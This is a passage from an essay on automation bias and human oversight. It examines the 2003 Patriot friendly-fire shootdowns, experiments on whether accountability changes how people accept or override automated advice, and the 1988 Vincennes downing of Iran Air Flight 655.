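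Patriot's automatic mode was better suited to a different kind of war than the one in Iraq. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, it borrowed its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little friendly traffic flies at that height. The Defense Science Board calculated that friendly flights over Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had labelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. At one in 1,000, there would have been 41 false missiles, and more than four in five "missiles" would have been friendly aircraft.

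Even so, trusting the label could be the right decision. Suppose a commander considers letting through a real missile, which might carry a chemical warhead, ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. By the threshold formula, the crew should then hold fire only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the label is wrong. A doctrine of trust does more obvious harm when a crew has a few seconds to find out more and the doctrine discourages it from using them.

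The Army's culture seems to have taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, sums up the lesson as reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The Army's tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Instructors concentrated on drills, and the Army's personnel system put inexperienced people in key positions.

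### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

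The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), named firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. Patriot crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and this crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The board thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. This is the best evidence that a doctrine of trust contributed to either shootdown, because it suggests that a more doubtful crew might have waited and that waiting would probably have prevented this one.

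The same board found several other causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and an IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed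 its procedures and rules of engagement.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to put a human decision back into the process, apparently because they wanted a "second look" before any engagement. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying tracks, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

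Ten days later Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s from central Iraq back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Within seconds another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators became "increasingly confident" as the reports corroborated one another.

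However, the reports weren't independent. Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radars, and a shared fault like this can make several radars report the same nonexistent object. Operators who treated each new report as further confirmation were counting much the same error more than once.

The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, but either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Patriot therefore fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, so it homed in on White's aircraft and killed him.

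In Central Command's shorter version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley calls the readiness order "tantamount to an order to engage", so the accounts may describe the same words, but they imply different errors. If the director meant to fire, this was an ordinary wrong acceptance, in which a person believed the system's label. If the director meant only to get ready, nobody had yet decided to shoot, and the rule that was supposed to provide a second look caused a preparatory order to result in a launch. More scepticism about the track might have helped in either case, but a better understanding of the controls would have been enough only in the second.

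*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, adds details that come partly from unnamed sources. According to Riggs, the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery nearly shot down the other F/A-18. Its officers also had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they examined the flight data. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the exact sequence will probably never be known.

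### How much of this was trust?

Several of the suspected causes worked differently in the two shootdowns.

| Suspected cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed identification equipment | The aircraft did not reply, and a reply would have saved it | IFF worked poorly throughout the war, but Hawley traces this error to radar interference |
| Poor data links | The battery had little contact with other units | The units were in contact and reinforced one another's mistake |
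| Thin training | The crew had practised little on false alarms | The director misunderstood, or forgot, what the order would do |
| All-or-nothing automation | The crew decided to fire | Readying a launcher started an automatic engagement |
| Trust in the system | The crew fired early on the system's label | Operators believed the track, though they had seen false ones before |

Either a working IFF transponder or a more patient Patriot crew would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Both the equipment and the doctrine therefore contributed, and responsibility cannot sensibly be divided between them in percentages. Waiting when it is safe to do so is the more general remedy, because it protects any aircraft with a broken transponder, not just the one that is repaired. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay might have killed the crew.

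Trust is a weaker explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown, because the battalion had good reasons to doubt its radars and had often done so. Riggs saw false missiles appear on its screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, the soldiers were preparing for an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from the company. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier admitted wondering at first whether it was real.

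These people did not believe that Patriot was infallible. Riggs writes of hundreds of false tracks during the war, which suggests that crews mostly recognised them or at least held their fire, although he does not say how many appeared when a battery was free to shoot. According to Riggs's sources, White's aircraft appeared with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, several batteries tracked it, and it resembled none of the false tracks that the crew had learned to discount. In the model's terms, that is a failure of discrimination. The crew had learned to catch one kind of mistake and then met another, as had the online workers who missed errors in applying the reporting rules.

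The battery that spared the other F/A-18 is further evidence that the doctrine of trust did not make crews incapable of doubt. It operated the same system under the same Army doctrine, but it had more time and used it to look at the flight data. The doctrine could still have made crews slower to look for the speed data when they had only seconds. No Patriot battalion had learned to doubt the system, so there is no group to compare them with.

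Long periods of inactivity may have contributed too. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Skitka's students had no doctrine of trust and had been working for little more than an hour when they stopped watching their gauges.

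Hawley's own explanation starts with Patriot's design, long before the crews' decisions. He thinks the designers automated whatever they could without working out what this left for people to do, or whether people could do it. In automatic mode, operators could influence an engagement at only a few points. The Defense Department required weapons of this kind to remain under "positive human control", but Hawley says officials would consider this requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

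Hawley's view is worth considering because he wrote a paper about these dangers in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. He had also argued against automatic mode for years, so he had a position to defend. He concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

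### Reprimand, restriction and retraining

The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and the board decided there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board's judgment of the evidence was a plain case of hindsight bias and the reprimand was unwarranted. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's investigators, however, found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though their public summary did not explain how.

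In December 2004 a spokeswoman for Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want any. Still, an officer in the tactical director's position could not have known beforehand that there would be no discipline, so trusting the machine did not reliably protect the officer from blame.

According to Riggs, the day after the battery shot down White, its radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was free to fire on its own authority, but its officers did not trust the display and held fire. His sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the crew was right, but a single real missile among the fifteen could have been a disaster. White's death apparently made the officers far more willing to override the system, whereas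 seeing three wrong figures in an emissions table had made no difference to Beck's online workers.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took the more drastic step of barring them from firing at anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask. The restriction made another shootdown of a friendly aircraft much less likely, but it also meant that Patriot might fail to stop a real attack, and in effect it took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the restriction did no observable harm. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley was writing in 2017.

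The Army accepted that the system is not always right. It added more oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and instructors began to show trainees how to question Patriot's classifications. The Defense Science Board had asked for more of this, including exercises with what it called "unbriefed surprises". But the courses became only slightly longer, and crews continued to leave their posts before they were fully proficient. When the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software, similar incidents still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

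## Experiments that make the overseer answerable

The Patriot officers who held fire on fifteen apparent missiles had just seen their own battery kill a friendly pilot. Fear of blame may have made them readier to override the system, but what they had learned about its radar may have done so too. One battery's experience isn't enough to separate the two effects. Researchers can separate them with an experiment that randomly selects which participants will have to answer for their decisions.

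Most researchers who have run experiments on making overseers answerable wanted to reduce automation bias. They measured how often people accepted wrong outputs, and often nothing else. Much of their evidence is therefore about whether accountability makes people check, and can't show whether it also makes them reject correct outputs.

### Accountable volunteers and accountable pilots

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) covers two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. But careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless person accountable might change little.

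Skitka, Mosier and Burdick avoided this problem in a 2000 paper by assigning accountability before the task began. People accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the automation more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Other kinds of accountability may not have the same effect, since an overseer who answers for speed, for example, has a reason to skip the check.

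RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presents this result as practical advice, reporting that making people answerable reduced automation bias, whereas greater proficiency with AI did not reliably do so. The experiment supports this for wrong acceptances, but it measured nothing else, so it cannot test the claim about blame. It may also have been poorly suited to detecting wrong overrides. If the participants had gauges that were always right, as Skitka's other volunteers did, anyone who checked them would have known whether the aid was wrong, and with so little doubt, fear of blame would have had little effect on their decisions. Most overseers, by contrast, have to check one imperfect source against another.

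In the earlier experiments on accountability and automation, the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed for the session, according to Wilkins's 2019 master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. An overseer whose manager might look through a log next month is under much weaker pressure than the participants were.

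Making professional pilots accountable, however, had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. These pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. When the researchers then looked at the pilots' own reports, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

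Perhaps pilots already feel so answerable for their aircraft that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. That would explain the first result and suggest that accountability works mainly on people who feel little of it beforehand, such as laboratory volunteers. The second result has the same weakness as the one from 1996, and the researchers obtained it only after the planned comparison had found no difference. Again, neither result concerns wrong overrides.

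The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An organisation that asks its overseers to explain themselves afterwards may therefore get honest accounts of evidence that never existed.

### Improvements that are hard to interpret

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, came closer to measuring both errors. They gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and made some of them accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

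An identification error in combat can mean firing on a friend or failing to recognise an enemy, and either can come from following the aid or from contradicting it. Shah and Bliss report a result for identification errors as a whole, which doesn't show how accountability changed the mix of errors. The students might have looked harder, or they might just have become more suspicious of all the aid's advice. As with Beck's sceptical workers, that suspicion might not help with a more accurate system.

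Wilkins tested accountability without an authority figure present. In a computer game about scheduling hospital patients, 40 students each ran one hospital while a software agent ran another. A student could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons, and the agent lent staff back similarly. Half the students read in their training slides that they would have to "justify" their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. Wilkins told the others that a hard drive had failed and nobody was recording data, and left an unplugged drive in view.

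| Average per student | Expecting an interview | Told of no recording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the student | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the total is not. Wilkins takes the extra lending as a sign that accountable students were more engaged with the whole system. It could equally be that lending to a partner is easy to defend in an interview. Students who expected an interview rated their effort, and how prepared they felt to justify their play, slightly lower than the other students did, though not significantly. So the prospect of questioning changed what students did without clearly improving the result. The agent gave no advice, so the thesis has no data on wrong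 acceptances or wrong overrides.

Older research on accountability between people helps explain this. Wilkins describes an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their opinion to someone who disagreed with them either thought about the question in a more complex way or shifted their opinion. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what audience they will face. At work, as Wilkins points out, people usually do know their audience. An overseer who answers to the manager who bought the system, or to one who has just apologised for its mistakes, can guess which decision that manager will like.

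### A warning against a reminder of responsibility

One German experiment directly compared accountability with a warning. In it, 93 people, most of them psychology students, played a personnel manager using an AI dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had at most ten minutes to choose and rank five applicants for head of a marketing department, then the same time to do so for branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

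The control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read instead about the right, under European data-protection law, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Participants in this group also read that they were obliged to verify the assessment, were responsible for the selection, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

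| Average per person | Control | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased checking on some measures, while the responsibility instruction had no significant effect on any of them. Neither instruction significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose, but the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did.

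The extra checking didn't help, perhaps partly because it focused on the wrong material. On the second job, the warned group's significant increase was in reading the chatbot interviews, but the dashboard's mistakes were visible only in the applicants' professional records. Across all 93 people, those who spent longer on the records chose better. The scores were also already above four out of five, which left little room to improve.

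The threshold model suggests why responsibility had so little effect. Someone who thinks one rating in a hundred is wrong, and would lose 10 points by missing an error, expects to lose 0.1 points by not checking a rating. Doubling the penalty raises that expected loss to 0.2 points. A warning that persuades the person that one rating in ten is wrong raises it to 1 point, even if the penalty stays at 10. People who believe the dashboard is right have no reason to check it, however responsible they are for the decision, unless something like a warning leads them to expect errors.

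The kind of responsibility may also matter, since some earlier research found that people do better when they answer for how they decide but not when they answer for the outcome. That can't fully explain the result here, because the responsible group expected questions about its reasoning. No one asked those questions, though, and students with no job to lose may not have worried about them. The control group may also have felt watched, as people in experiments often do.

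The responsible group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data-protection law. But the control group had read nothing about that law, so the difference may show only that people remembered their instructions.

The experiment was too small to rule out that reminding people of their responsibility works as well as warning them. On the first job, the responsible group opened about 2 more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 fewer to 8 more. The warning's effect, about 7 more pages, falls inside that interval.

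The score also does not isolate wrong overrides. Participants had to choose exactly five of ten applicants, so each unsuitable one they chose displaced a suitable one. Someone who trusted an inflated rating could therefore get the same score as someone who overrode a deserved one.

### Umpires under review

None of these experiments imposed a consequence that anyone had much reason to fear. Professional tennis umpires began to face one in 2006, when players at top tournaments gained the right to challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, displayed the bounce on a large screen for the players and the crowd. The system had already been recording matches for broadcasters, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, could compare umpires' calls before and after the change. Their data cover 698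 matches, 109 of them from before the change.

Review made wrongly calling a ball out much more awkward for umpires than wrongly calling it in. A successful challenge to a wrong "in" call simply gives the challenger the point. But when the umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play has stopped and the rally can't be resumed. The umpire has to decide whether the other player could have reached the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. Either decision may infuriate one of the players.

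As the threshold rule predicts, umpires called more close balls in. For balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, the share called in rose from 42.8 to 49 per cent. Umpires made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in, but their mistake rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires came to care 37 per cent more about wrongly calling a ball out. If they had cared equally about both mistakes before, they would now have needed to be about 58 per cent sure that a ball was out before calling it out, up from 50 per cent.

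Umpires also seem to have tried harder when they faced more blame, where effort could help. On balls between 20 and 100 millimetres from the line, their error rate fell by about 2 percentage points, from 8 or 9 per cent. On the closest balls, their ability to tell in from out barely changed, but their cutoff between the two calls shifted. This is the clearest demonstration in the field that being open to correction can change both how well people tell cases apart and where they set the cutoff, and that which of these changes depends on how hard the decision is.

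The shift may not have distorted the umpires' judgement. Before review, about 52 per cent of the closest balls were in, but umpires called only 43 per cent in. Afterwards, 51 per cent were in and umpires called 49 per cent in. People tend to see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is, which makes a ball look more "out", and the new pressure may have partly cancelled that bias. But the total mistake rate on the closest serves rose by 7 points, from 32 per cent, even though the calls were more balanced.

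The comparison has no control group, and only seven tournaments come from the earlier period. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, so some unrelated change could have contributed. However, the pool of umpires and their training stayed much the same, and officials did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires for the first couple of years. Umpires mainly risked public embarrassment and an argument. The shift was also larger in the early rounds, where umpires tend to be less skilled. This fits the model, since umpires who cannot see better can only move the cutoff.

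In tennis, the machine checks the person rather than the other way round, so no umpire overrode anything. The nearest equivalent is calling a ball out, which stops play, and review made umpires less willing to do it. An overseer who can halt an automated process might well respond the same way if a mistaken halt is public and hard to undo. The overseer would then make fewer wrong overrides and more wrong acceptances, the opposite of the blame claim.

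### When the disagreement goes on file

*Radiologist burnout* (2026) reports that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the patient's images, so anyone who later sues can see if the radiologist disagreed with the AI. It also cites a survey in which over half of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping AI results on file affects radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first reading was without AI. For the other three, the researchers supplied invented AI results, 78 of them right and 12 wrong, and told the radiologists beforehand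 whether these results would stay on file. In the last session, the results also included a box around anything suspicious. The researchers left out one radiologist who had guessed that the experiment was about their own behaviour.

| Radiologists' errors where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan ordered for healthy lungs (8 cases) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
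| Cancer not followed up (4 cases) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

In both rows the radiologist wrongly accepts the AI's result, a false alarm in the first and a false all-clear in the second. Keeping the result on file increased both errors, although only the increase in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when a record of any disagreement would be kept. This is the penalty for failed deviations that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, and it makes people more likely to follow the AI.

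The second row is the better test of the blame claim, because there the AI had called a cancer patient normal. A radiologist worried about missing a cancer could have ordered a scan anyway for self-protection. Overriding the AI was both the cautious choice and the right one, but the record did not make the radiologists do it more often.

These numbers are very small, however. Five radiologists reading 8 cases makes 40 readings, so the significant difference between keeping and deleting the results is about two readings. The difference in missed cancers is about one reading in 20. No patient could sue, and the researchers had told everyone in every session that they would compare the radiologists' performance. A record that could be used in a real lawsuit could have a larger effect, or a different one.

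The radiologists did better with the AI than without it on the 78 cases where it was right. The main results do not compare kept and deleted records on those cases, where overriding the AI would be an error.

### Whom a jury would blame

Whether fear of liability makes doctors more or less willing to follow an AI should depend on what courts punish. Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from using AI, because the law favours standard treatment and an AI may recommend something else. To test this, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge an imaginary doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed.

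Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient's condition worsened in every version, and participants had to assume that the treatment was the cause. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

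| What the doctor did | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected the AI's standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Followed the AI, non-standard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected the AI's non-standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice when it recommended the standard dose. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings differed little whether the doctor followed the advice or rejected it. Tobia and colleagues had found the same pattern among Americans five years earlier.

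Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment isolates the effect of the AI's support. Among the Americans, a doctor who followed the AI's advice scored 0.42 points higher than one who went against it, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. German doctors gave the AI's support more weight when the dose was non-standard (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24 points, not statistically significant). Among German adults, the AI's support for a non-standard dose made almost no difference.

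A doctor who took these ratings as a guide would lean towards the AI when unsure, and would think hardest before contradicting it on a standard treatment. That incentive is a reason to expect liability to produce wrong acceptances in medicine, but the ratings don't measure what doctors do. Even the worst-rated doctor scored above the midpoint of the scale, and participants judged whether the decision was reasonable rather than giving a verdict or setting damages. The claim that they judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice alike also depends on a lenient test, which treats anything smaller than half a standard deviation (about 0.8 points for the Americans) as no difference.

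The scenario also contained no obvious sign that the AI was wrong. Robert Jones, by contrast, had a cliff in front of him, and the magistrates were no more lenient because he had followed his satnav. Jurors might be equally hard on a doctor who followed an AI's advice despite a plain warning in the patient's notes.

### How much of this supports wrong overrides

There is very little experimental support for the blame claim. None of these experiments shows that people who bear more of the blame reject more of the same system's correct outputs, mostly because none counted those rejections separately. Skitka and her colleagues measured over-reliance, Shah and Bliss reported both kinds of error together, and Wilkins's participants received no advice they could reject. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat randomly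 assigned accountability to people receiving algorithmic advice, but they were testing whether it stops people from following advice selectively when it matches their stereotypes.

So overseers who face blame could often be overriding AI systems wrongly without anyone having noticed. But most of the evidence on the direction of the effect suggests that blame makes overseers less likely to intervene. Radiologists agreed slightly more with a wrong AI when its output was kept on record, mock jurors were hardest on the doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give ordinary care, and umpires became less willing to stop play when their calls could be reviewed.

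There is better support for the broader claim that people who expect criticism move towards the decision they will find easier to defend. The tennis data are good evidence for it. If the claim is right, heavy blame would produce wrong overrides only in certain jobs, such as those where following the machine looks lazy, or where stopping it looks prudent and nobody ever learns that the stop was unnecessary. The Patriot battery was probably in that position after White's death, because its officers had just seen what wrongly accepting the machine's decision could do and had no comparable experience of letting a missile through.

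This would not be difficult to test. In Bernstein's experiment, five radiologists each read 78 X-rays with a correct AI result, so each session gave 390 chances to observe a wrong override, compared with 60 to observe a wrong acceptance. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which they tell some radiologists that they alone would answer for a mistake, and others that the hospital or the manufacturer would share the blame.

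## Two naval shootdowns under command responsibility: the Vincennes and the Gettysburg

Nobody has run that experiment yet, and the nearest substitute is command at sea. Navies hold a warship's captain responsible for nearly everything that happens aboard, so if blame makes people wrongly override machines, captains with automated air defences should be making that error. Kahn and colleagues cited the *Vincennes* as a case of people overriding a system that was right, but the Navy's own investigation supports only part of that reading.

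### The Stark and the rules that followed

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but never fired at it. The Navy removed the captain, Glenn Brindel, from command and reprimanded both him and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the ship's weapons at the time. Neither faced a court-martial, but both left the service.

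Commanders in the Gulf then got revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described them a year later in his comments on the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He said captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". Every ship arriving in the Gulf got a briefing on the rules and on the Navy's past experience there.

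A captain who sees an aircraft approaching can err by firing on a harmless one or by letting an attacker through. After the *Stark*, it was clear that letting an attacker through could kill sailors and end the captain's career. Captains probably knew of no comparable punishment for firing too soon. By the threshold formula, this difference should have made them readier to fire. But the new rules also widened their authority to fire first, which would have made even a captain with no fear of punishment readier to fire.

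Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio and shot down none of them. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft, including seven F-14 fighters, and two were airliners. Some of the aircraft presumably answered or turned away, but the figures are still evidence that the attack on the *Stark* had not made every captain quick to fire.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

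On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the AEGIS system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, describes how the ship's captain, William Rogers, had followed the boats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after his helicopter crew reported that one of them had fired at the helicopter. During the gunfight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people aboard. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that was also a military airfield.

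AEGIS detected the Airbus almost immediately and measured its height, speed and course accurately. But operators could not tell an aircraft's size from the radar, so somebody had to identify the plane. As the Airbus crossed the coast, an operator followed procedure and labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", which meant only that nobody had yet shown it to be harmless.

A stray signal then made the label more specific. The ship's identification supervisor had a panel for querying aircraft transponders, which reply with a code. The panel picked up replies from one area at a time, and that area didn't follow the selected aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the panel probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield.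 The reply used a military code that Navy intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14. A colleague queried the Airbus again and got only a civilian code. Iranian military aircraft used civilian codes too, so this didn't rule out an F-14, and the label stayed.

The crew also had an airline timetable. According to Cox, the sailor who checked it found no matching flight because Flight 655 was late, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the room was dark.

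When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the crew told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. The crew broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies, but the aircraft did not answer. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. At 20 miles his air-warfare adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter.

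Then, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers fired two missiles when the aircraft was about 10 miles away and destroyed it. The message the *Vincennes* sent afterwards differs sharply from the data AEGIS recorded.

| | The ship's message | AEGIS data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
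| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | A military code and a civilian one | A civilian code only |

Rogers had little time to discover any of this. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and his decision. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Rogers had known of the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and Crowe put it at less than five minutes. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute once the aircraft came close. Meanwhile, a shell had jammed in the ship's forward gun, and the ship turned so violently to bring the other gun to bear that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

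### How a climbing aircraft became a descending one

Investigators never established why the petty officer reported a descent. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The petty officer had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and by the end he was shouting. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude. At least one of the mistakes was an error of memory, since the 7,800 feet that a supervisor recalled was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

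Cox gives a more mechanical explanation. AEGIS first tracked the Airbus as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship, the *Sides*, was using for it. The computer gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the Airbus, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the American jet.

This may not conflict with Fogarty's finding that no "track crossover" occurred. His reason was that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, which does not rule out somebody looking up the old number. The Department of Defense timeline offers some support for Cox. About two minutes before the launch, one operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That speed is much closer than the airliner's to the one in the ship's message.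 Looking up the old number cannot explain all the reports, because several people thought they had seen the descent on their own screens, but it may have started or reinforced the mistake.

### Override, misreading or fear of another Stark

Kahn and colleagues assume that AEGIS had identified a civilian aircraft. Crowe wrote that AEGIS was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this remained a matter for human judgement. He is right that AEGIS gave Rogers no "airliner" label to reject, but it did show a civilian code and a steady climb, which both pointed away from an attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

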